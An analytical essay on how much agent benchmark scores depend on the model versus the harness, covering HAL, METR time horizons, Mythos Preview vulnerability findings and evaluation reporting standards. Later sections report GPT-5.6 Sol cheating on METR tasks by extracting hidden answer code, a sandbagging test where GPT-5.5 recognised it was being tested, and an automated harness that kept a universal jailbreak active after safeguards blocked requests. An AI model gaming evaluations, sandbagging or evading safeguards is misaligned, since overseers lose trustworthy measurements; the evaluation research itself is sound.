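HAL's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are simple enough to do by hand.

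| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

The two model averages, 51 and 29, are each 11 points from the overall average of 40, so the model variance is 11² = 121. The harness averages are each 17 points from 40, so the harness variance is 17² = 289. With no interaction between model and harness, Sonnet would score 40 + 11 + 17 = 68 in SWE-Agent, which is its actual score. The other three scores also fit, so the interaction is 0. The total variance is therefore 121 + 289 = 410, and the harness accounts for about 70% of it.

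Yet the harness doesn't change which model scores higher. Both models score 34 points lower with the generalist harness, and Sonnet leads by 22 points with either one. A large harness share makes it misleading to compare scores from different harnesses, but it isn't by itself a reason to doubt a ranking from one harness.

The two Opus models on CORE-Bench Hard are a very different case. Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent and 77.8% in Claude Code, while Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% and 42.2% respectively. The model variance and the harness variance are both about 44, and the interaction is about 123, or 58% of the total. Most of the variation therefore comes from how well the model and harness fit together, and no arithmetic rule can attribute that part to one or the other.

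Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8 does not show this distinction, because their averages for the model and for the harness both include the interaction. Splitting their nine scores with the formula gives about 88% to the harness, 3% to the model and 9% to the interaction. When they state their thesis in terms of the formula, they count the interaction as part of the harness's share, though they could equally have counted it as part of the model's.

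The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Sonnet's and GPT-5's scores fell by the same number of percentage points in the generalist harness, so the interaction is zero on that scale. But Sonnet's odds of success (successes divided by failures) fell by a factor of about 4 and GPT-5's by a factor of about 6, so the interaction is not zero when measured in odds.

### Why the share is not a fixed fact

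The 70% figure is for two models in two harnesses. It is quite different for other models in HAL's table, even with the same harnesses, SWE-Agent and the generalist harness.

| Models compared | Model variance | Harness variance | Interaction | Harness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Medium | 121 | 289 | 0 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 361 | 196 | 9 | 35% |
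| GPT-5 Medium and o4-mini Low | 0.25 | 420.25 | 12.25 | 97% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker model, scored 24% and 2%. Comparing it with Sonnet widens the gap between models and halves the harness's share of the variation in scores. GPT-5 and o4-mini have almost the same average, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the variation in their scores. All three rows use the same harnesses.

Heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences within a population, has the same problem. If everyone grows up with the same diet, a larger share of the remaining variation in height comes from genes, so heritability rises although nobody's genes have changed. Heritability also does not measure how many centimetres of one person's height come from genes. In the same way, a harness share of 70% does not mean that the harness produced 70% of Sonnet's 68% score.

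Zhang and colleagues' result depends heavily on which models and harnesses they chose. They picked three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were nearly equal, and they built their harnesses to differ, starting from one with no error recovery. Both choices raise the ratio. Repeating their calculation without the minimal harness, which few developers would use in a product, lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. The SWE-bench Pro comparison has a similar weakness, since it compares six models from the top of a leaderboard with a single change of harness.

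Zhang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They limit the thesis to models of comparable strength, do not claim that the 7.8 figure holds in general, and list the lack of a standard way to sample harnesses as an open problem. That problem may have no good solution. A geneticist can name the population that a sample came from, but there is no complete list of harnesses, and anyone can quickly write a new one that performs badly.

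Their result is still useful for choosing between models of similar strength, since improving the harness may help more than switching models, but it would be a poor guide for choosing between this year's best model and one from three years ago.

### Similar pass rates at very different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller effects on scores. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a command-line benchmark. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two harnesses. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. With 50 tasks, only MiniMax's 8-point gap came close to being distinguishable from chance.

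The paper's own count of solved tasks is slightly lower in four of the six combinations, which would make the largest gap 10 points, still far below the 34 points that HAL found. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, including a shared guide to debugging and testing. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes one of the main ways harnesses differ, so their range of 0 to 8 points may understate the difference a user would see when switching products.

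Agents with equal total scores can also differ in which tasks they solve. When the task was to write a new program, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69% of attempts and the other two in 38%, though the exact figures are unreliable because there were only eight such tasks. OpenHands-SDK did worse than the other two on other kinds of task.

Vats and Golev's main finding is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models, although it took only slightly more turns. They cite a similar example from the original Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, with a 65-fold difference in input tokens.

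The factor of 40 may be inflated by differences in how tokens were counted. With Qwen, Goose reported about 13,500 tokens per task over an average of 18 turns, or roughly 750 per turn. That is less than some system prompts, which a harness normally resends every turn. The totals for the other two harnesses include cached tokens (repeated text that providers usually charge for at a lower rate), but Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out most of the text it resends. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. Between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which they counted in the same way, the difference is a factor of 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

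Even a 1.8-fold difference in cost matters to whoever is paying, and the pass rate doesn't show it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that testers can still use CORE-Bench to study agents' efficiency and reliability when accuracy on it approaches the maximum.

### When a ranking of systems is also a ranking of models

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) appears to offer direct evidence that rankings hold when the harness changes. Ndzomga tried to predict results on a full benchmark from a small part of it, across eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. With new harnesses, predictions of scores became less accurate, but predictions of rank order stayed accurate. Testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and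 largely preserved the order.

But Ndzomga ranks agents, each of which is a model in a harness. The result means that a short test ranks these pairs in nearly the same order as a long one. It does not mean that Sonnet will still beat GPT-5 after both move to another harness, so it is compatible with much of what Zhang and colleagues claim.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used 29,923 runs from HAL to measure how reliable rankings of model-harness pairs are and, separately, how reliable rankings of models are. Their reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in a ranking that would persist if someone repeated the evaluation under new conditions. Across the nine benchmarks, it ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for model-harness pairs and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

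Their formula for models shows where the difference comes from:

reliability = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MH)/h + σ²(e)/(t·h)]

Here σ²(M) is the variance between models, t is the number of tasks and h is the number of harnesses. The term σ²(MT) measures how much particular tasks suit particular models, σ²(MH) does the same for harnesses, and σ²(e) is the remaining noise. The formula omits the variance between harnesses because a harness that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking. Adding tasks shrinks the σ²(MT) and σ²(e) terms in the denominator, but only adding harnesses shrinks the σ²(MH) term. Hardy and colleagues quantify Jo and Wilson's point about the limits of asking more questions, estimating that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of HAL's model rankings by at most 0.10.

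Reliability was lowest on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, because the choice of harness largely decides which company's models score higher. Kapoor and colleagues had already found in HAL's results that Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

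Model rankings agreed most closely across harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.85, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 still changed places there. Two models can switch order even when the rankings agree well overall. The agreement estimates are also rough because most benchmarks had only two harnesses. On Online Mind2Web, agreement could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58.

Like the harness share, reliability depends on the models in the sample. A benchmark that easily separates strong models from weak ones may be unable to rank five strong ones. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating reliability as the set of competing models changes. They also find that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75.

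Whether a fixed-harness comparison ranks two models correctly depends on the better model's average lead across harnesses and how much that lead varies between them. Sonnet led GPT-5 by 22 points in both of HAL's harnesses, so either would have given the right order. Opus 4.5 led Opus 4.1 by an average of 13 points, but its results ranged from 9 points behind in CORE-Agent to 36 points ahead in Claude Code.

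A tester with only one harness can measure one model's lead over another but not the swing between harnesses. Measuring the swing requires testing both models in at least one more harness of a clearly different design, and Zhang and colleagues recommend this two-by-two grid as a minimum. If the same model leads in both harnesses and the lead is too large to be chance, it is reasonable to call that model better at these tasks, at least in harnesses like the two tested. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* introduces AlphaDiana, software that standardises the tasks, budgets and scoring for such comparisons.

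A single-harness ranking is less trustworthy when developers have tuned the harness around one model, because the tuning favours that model. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness from LangChain, a maker of agent software, that raised one model's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score from 52.8% to 66.5% but did less well with a different model. A harness in which nearly every attempt fails cannot rank models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini at high effort each solved one task in 50 in HAL's generalist harness, although they had scored 24% and 50% in SWE-Agent.

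Epoch AI suggests choosing the harness to fit the question. A simple shared harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough to compare models, but products like Claude Code are needed to find out the most that current AI can do. HAL tested Opus 4.5 the first way and Carlini tested it the second way, and only Carlini's result showed that the benchmark was nearly solved.

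## A small model in a strong pipeline for finding software flaws

Whether an ability belongs to the model or to the harness became a policy question in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its skill at attacking software. Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start fixing their software before similar models became widely available.

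Withholding a model makes the most sense if its weights are what an attacker lacks. Within days, a security company claimed that cheap public models could do much of the same analysis and that the advantage came from the system around the model.

### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple harness. It puts a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, starts Claude Code with Mythos Preview, and asks the model to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, runs the program and checks its guesses. Many copies work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model ranked most likely to contain something interesting. A final copy reads each report and filters out trivial findings. For memory errors, the harness also uses AddressSanitizer, a conventional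 tool that detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, which makes imagined flaws easy to reject.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, in this case to give an attacker complete control of a server.

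Anthropic's tests of its older models are the best evidence that the weights mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In another test, each model got one run on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. On a five-level severity scale, Opus 4.6 got no higher than level three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

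Outsiders could check little of this. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it had those reports at the time.

### Reproductions with public models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight smaller or cheaper models on flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model worked out the whole chain of errors and another got part of it.

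Fort gave the models a great deal of help. He isolated the flawed function, told them that an important length value came from the network, and asked for an assessment. Some prompts contained further hints, such as a suggestion to consider number wraparound, which the OpenBSD flaw depends on. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay replying to the sceptics, objects that the small models succeeded only because someone had told them where to look and what to look for. Fort says that he did not test discovery in a full codebase. He argues that a good harness would narrow the search in the same way, but his experiment doesn't include such a harness.

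A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort reran six models three times on each version of the function.

| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Cleared the repaired version | Fort's grade on OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
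| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

Three of the six reported a flaw every time, whether or not there was one. They had often calculated the overflow in the flawed version correctly, so they weren't guessing, but a user couldn't tell from their verdicts which version was safe. Harding and Sharadin's test of changing the question exposes the same weakness. The repaired function is a hard case because it looks much like the flawed one, so false alarms may be rarer on ordinary code.

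Fort takes the false alarms as further evidence that the system matters, since something has to filter them out. That is reasonable, but in Anthropic's harness Mythos Preview itself did much of the filtering, and a weak model may not be able to do that. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a competing system.

Some later accounts left out the test conditions. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's published anecdotes with smaller, cheaper models, which is a stronger claim than Fort's tests support. In a comment on the reply essay, Fort distinguished these "toy experiments" from his company's full system, which AISLE says compares well with Mythos Preview on publicly credited discoveries. That system has found real flaws in heavily audited software, but it has used a range of models, including Anthropic's. Its record is therefore evidence that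 a good harness works well with capable models, but it is little evidence of what a very small model can do.

*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports a more realistic test by Vidoc Security, another company that sells security software. Vidoc ran two strong models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in OpenCode. Its staff chose the file, the model divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three attempts. Neither fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video, or wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

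On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 failed in all three. Both models ran in the same harness, so the difference came from the model, or at least from how well each model suited that harness. Vidoc did not try to build exploits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Across about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The advance in finding flaws is harder to measure. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose after the launch, reaching 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models with the same budget might have found many of these flaws. In curl, a heavily audited library that other AI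 tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

### Nine planted flaws

Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Policy Should Target Systems, Not Models*, used a much smaller model, with 1.2 billion parameters, that can run on a laptop. They built a pipeline around it to search for flaws in a program they had written themselves. The program had about 550 lines of C code in five files, with nine planted flaws, including memory errors and a password written into the code. It also contained safe uses of dangerous functions, to fool simple scanners.

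The pipeline first examines the source code. Fixed text patterns flag suspicious lines, and copies of the model with different roles search the code and cite lines that look dangerous. A lookup table then corrects the model's label when the cited line clearly matches a known type of flaw. In the second stage, the pipeline runs the program under AddressSanitizer with handwritten inputs and variations generated by the model, and checks for crashes. An earlier version of the paper describes eight handwritten inputs, each aimed at one of the planted flaws.

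The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes, using seven agents over three rounds. Riegler and colleagues then switched off the text patterns, the handwritten inputs and the label correction. Without them, the same model cited lines from two of the nine flaws and labeled only one of those correctly. None of its own inputs crashed the program. Some were cut off partway through a command, and others contained the names of constants from the source code where the program expected their values.

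The full score is a poor guide to how well the pipeline would do on other software, because Riegler and colleagues revised the pipeline five times against these same nine flaws. They describe the result as close to a "fixed point of its own design". One early version scored 100% because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the code.

They put more weight on the gap between nine and zero, but the nine includes flaws found in the source code, while the zero includes only crashes. A password written into the code is a flaw that can't cause a crash. Counting flaws found by either route gives the model without the handmade parts a score of two. Even that number is uncertain, because the model's citations matched anywhere from none to four of the flaws in different runs of the same configuration.

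The test also kept AddressSanitizer and the multi-agent setup, so it doesn't measure the model alone. A different harness might have produced better results with the same model. For example, clear instructions on how to write a valid input could have prevented some of the failures.

### What the pipeline finds without a model

Riegler and colleagues conclude that on this target the score belongs to the harness, since removing its handmade parts removes nearly all the successes. Removal tests like this can overstate a component's contribution when two components depend on each other. For example, when a model multiplies long numbers by calling a calculator, removing either one drops the score to almost zero, so someone who ran only one of the two tests would attribute the whole score to the part they removed.

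The missing experiment is to run the pipeline with no model. Riegler and colleagues don't report one. Suppose it would find x of the nine flaws. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, adds the components one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. With two components there are only two orders. Using the zero from the crash test as the model's score without the handmade parts, the division is:

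| Order | Credit to the model | Credit to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then pipeline | 0 | 9 |
| Pipeline first, then model | 9 − x | x |
| Average | (9 − x)/2 | (9 + x)/2 |

If the pipeline finds no flaws without a model, the model and the pipeline each get credit for 4.5. If it finds seven, the model gets credit for one and the pipeline for eight. If it finds all nine, the model gets no credit. The published results, nine flaws with the handmade parts and zero crashes without them, would be the same in all three cases.

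x is probably high. Riegler and colleagues attribute seven of the flaws to text patterns and handwritten inputs, and an eighth to a specialised search. The model helped identify the ninth, the password, but a search had also found it. If the patterns, inputs and searches would all work without the model, x is nine.

The pipeline found six flaws with three agents, eight with five and nine with seven. The additional copies of the model may have helped, or each new agent may simply have added more search patterns and run more of the handwritten inputs. Replacing the model's output with random text and keeping everything else the same would help show whether the model contributed.

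If the model's own score is two, the division changes slightly, to (11 − x)/2 for the model and (7 + x)/2 for the pipeline. When x is nine, the model now gets credit for one flaw, even though the complete pipeline would find just as many without it. This is because the Shapley value counts both orders, and in one of them the model is added first and finds two flaws by itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The same averaging attributes roughly 61 points of that jump to the model and roughly 31 to the harness. In both cases, the equal split of the joint part is a rule of the method, and no experiment could show that it is the true division.

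### What follows for rules that restrict the strongest models

A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how much worse an attacker's best system would be if it had to use the best model still available, which neither share measures. Riegler and colleagues' experiment can't measure this either, because they never put a stronger model in the pipeline. Even if they had, it could not have scored higher, because the pipeline already found all nine flaws with the small model.

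The earlier version of their paper nonetheless claimed that the "capability class" behind the restrictions on Mythos Preview was reproducible at effectively zero cost. Finding planted flaws in a few hundred lines is much easier than searching an operating system for unknown ones. The handwritten inputs make the difference especially large, because only someone who already knows about a flaw can write an input aimed at it. Text patterns and crash detectors work on unfamiliar programs, but they can miss flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, the flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg had escaped automated testing and human reviewers since 2010.

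In the more careful current version, Riegler and colleagues accept that the experiment doesn't generalise and that model restrictions buy time, and they treat such restrictions as a complement to better testing of whole systems. They also cite stronger evidence from AgentFlow, a program that automatically redesigns its own harness. Using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser, two of them critical. This open-ended discovery didn't require a restricted model, but it took 192 high-end processors running for a week.

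One defence of restricting models is that most attackers lack the skill to build a good harness. Riegler and colleagues reply that these policies are aimed at state-backed groups and organised criminals, who do have the skill, and that anyone can copy a harness once it is published. But this reply leaves out people with little expertise who could use a strong model in a simple harness. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Restricting the model stops others from doing the same for a while. It also hinders skilled groups if Mythos Preview is as far ahead at building exploits as Epoch AI's comparison suggests.

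How long the restriction helps depends on how soon other models catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI warns that these gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's more recent jump.

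## How evaluators report what they tested

AISI's comparison of V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 names two models. Most published results also name models, although an agent test always runs a model in some harness on some budget. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, describes one of its benchmarks as measuring "the capability of a model" to develop exploits for a given vulnerability.

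Headlines have to be short, and naming only the model does little harm if readers can find out what else was in the set-up and how much it affected the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and AISI have published experiments that help show how much the set-up matters.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the agent's speed, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

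METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results under model names such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each result comes from a model running in a harness. METR first uses a small set of development tasks to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate test set. Keeping the sets separate prevents METR from choosing a harness because it happened to do best on the test tasks.

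Most of the measurements use one of two harnesses. ReAct is the simple loop that Starace also tested. Triframe is more elaborate. Before every action, one subagent suggests a strategy, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals, and the harness carries out the highest-rated one. METR measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so comparing their horizons doesn't hold the harness fixed. In preliminary results, each model appeared to do better in the harness METR gave it. METR's approach is close to Harding and Sharadin's advice to test each model under the conditions that suit it, and it supports a claim about what a model can do in the better of a few general-purpose harnesses.

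When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it both enlarged the test set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness.

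Some of the new estimates were very different. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software to find out how much the move to Inspect had contributed to the changes.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
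| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

METR concludes that the new software explains a relatively small share of the changes. That is plausible for the overall trend, since some models went up and others down. For a single model the difference can be as much as a third, although the estimates are too uncertain to take each figure literally. When METR compared scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR considers this reasonable evidence that those two were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same with either software, at 116 and 119 minutes. GPT-5 wasn't in either comparison, so it is unknown how much of its 55% rise came from the new tasks and how much from the new software.

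The long-run trend also combines different set-ups, because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models and joined them to the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. Since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, which METR puts down to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. METR published both sets of data, so readers can see that this acceleration came from a change in the measurement. (In March it also corrected a statistical mistake, so the January figures are not its current ones.)

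### Whether products do better than METR's harnesses

In February, METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and found that neither product was significantly better than ReAct or Triframe. The test addressed sceptics' suspicion that ReAct and Triframe understate what models can do in Claude Code or Codex, which have had far more engineering. When METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the horizons, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, 32 million instead of 8 million, barely changed its horizon.

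On CORE-Bench Hard, by contrast, Claude Code raised the same model's score from 42.2% to 77.8%. The results may differ because METR's harnesses suit its tasks better than CORE-Agent suited CORE-Bench. They may also differ because people usually supervise these products as they work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan, found that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

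METR tested only two models in this round, and its adapted versions of the products were still rough. The experiment is fairly good evidence that METR wasn't badly underrating those models. It is weak evidence about harnesses in general, because all four harnesses were reasonable choices for the work.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the marking rule mattered much more. METR (2026) tested Sol in ReAct and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in that harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, and if it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks a harness's prompts can affect how often a model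 cheats, so the effect of the marking rule depends partly on the harness.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, again presents the results as capabilities of models. Marking gets harder as the tasks become more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of the new tasks required models to design AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such a score depends on the judges' standards as well as on the model and the harness.

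### Budget on AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI agents can practise attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a small, weakly defended company that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. "Cooling Tower" represents an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, in AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint (saved version of the weights) of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

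So the name "Claude Mythos Preview" covers at least two sets of weights with different results. The improvement from three successes to six may be random variation. If both checkpoints had the same 45% chance of success, their totals over ten attempts each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

AISI also varied the token budget on its ranges. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The result at 100 million tokens is therefore a lower bound on what the same model could do in the same harness with a larger budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance "under that harness and budget" and not as a ceiling.

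Anyone assessing the danger also needs to know what a successful attack costs. If each attempt costs c and has an independent chance p of success, the expected cost of one success is c/p. At three successes in ten attempts, that is about 3.3c. Suppose that doubling the token budget doubles the cost of an attempt and raises the success rate to five in ten. The expected cost of one success rises to 2c/0.5 = 4c, so an attacker would do better to make more attempts on the smaller budget. This assumes that failed attempts have no other drawback for the attacker, such as alerting the defenders. OpenAI suggests that testers report the expected cost per success where they can measure it.

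### Three claims that need different harnesses

In May 2026, OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators of AI models, including its own. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which kind of claim a test is meant to support, because each kind needs a different set-up.

| Claim | Harness | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a task under strong elicitation | The strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | The harness, tools, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a credible proxy for the capability |
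| One system outperforms another | A shared harness, or a standard set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared conditions and their known limitations |
| A system's safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by a specified kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this division. The 99.9% supports a claim about what Astra can do under strong elicitation, and the 62.7% supports a comparison with Sol's 7.8%. But in its launch announcement, three months after publishing the playbook, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. The playbook tells evaluators to label a comparison between separately optimised set-ups as a comparison between systems. Even with that label, the comparison would have been misleading, because OpenAI had optimised only Astra's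 set-up.

In a safeguard test, the harness can be one of the attacker's tools. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. The experts then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and preserved it across turns, even after the safeguards had blocked a request. A test with hand-typed prompts could have made the attack look less severe. OpenAI also warns of the opposite mistake of giving the simulated attacker a larger budget than any real one would have.

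OpenAI proposes its own Codex as an example of a shared harness for coding agents. A shared harness would make results easier to compare, and other companies can inspect Codex because it is open source. But METR points out that OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models, so comparing models in Codex might favour OpenAI's. OpenAI also asks evaluators to use at least Codex when testing its models. METR's experiment gives some reason to use other harnesses too, since GPT-5 did at least as well in Triframe as in Codex.

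The playbook lists five ways a score can mislead even with a suitable harness. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse the task, have seen the answer in its training data, face an impossible task, or deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. Apollo, another outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by telling it that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised the test, compared with none in the control samples. The correct answers are reassuring, but they don't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

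### What a full report would contain

OpenAI's list is written for readers who already know why the test matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard begins with the danger that the test is supposed to detect. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Companies run chemical and biological tests partly to meet their own safety policies and the EU's Code of Practice.

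STREAM's section on elicitation has three requirements. A report should give the exact version of the model, which would have distinguished the two Mythos checkpoints. It should state which safeguards were active and how the testers adapted to them. It should also describe the elicitation in enough detail, which in practice means the prompts, tools, harness and any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needs particular care because the tested model is then not quite the one the company will release.

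A separate section is for reporting the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. If a company reports scores with and without a search tool, for example, readers can see how much the tool affects the score.

STREAM also asks companies to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. This is valuable because a low score may reflect only weak elicitation, so a company that wants to rule a capability out has to defend its elicitation as well as report the score.

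Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" that starts from what a higher score is supposed to mean. It has four items:

- the meaning of capability that the score assumes
- whether the tasks depend on distinct underlying skills
- which sources of variation the tester averaged over, and which were held fixed
- whether the conclusions survive a different theory of capability

The first item sounds abstract, but it can change a result. The usual score is the share of questions answered correctly. Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, instead estimates an ability θ from the probability of a right answer. In its most common form,

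P(correct) = σ(aθ − b)

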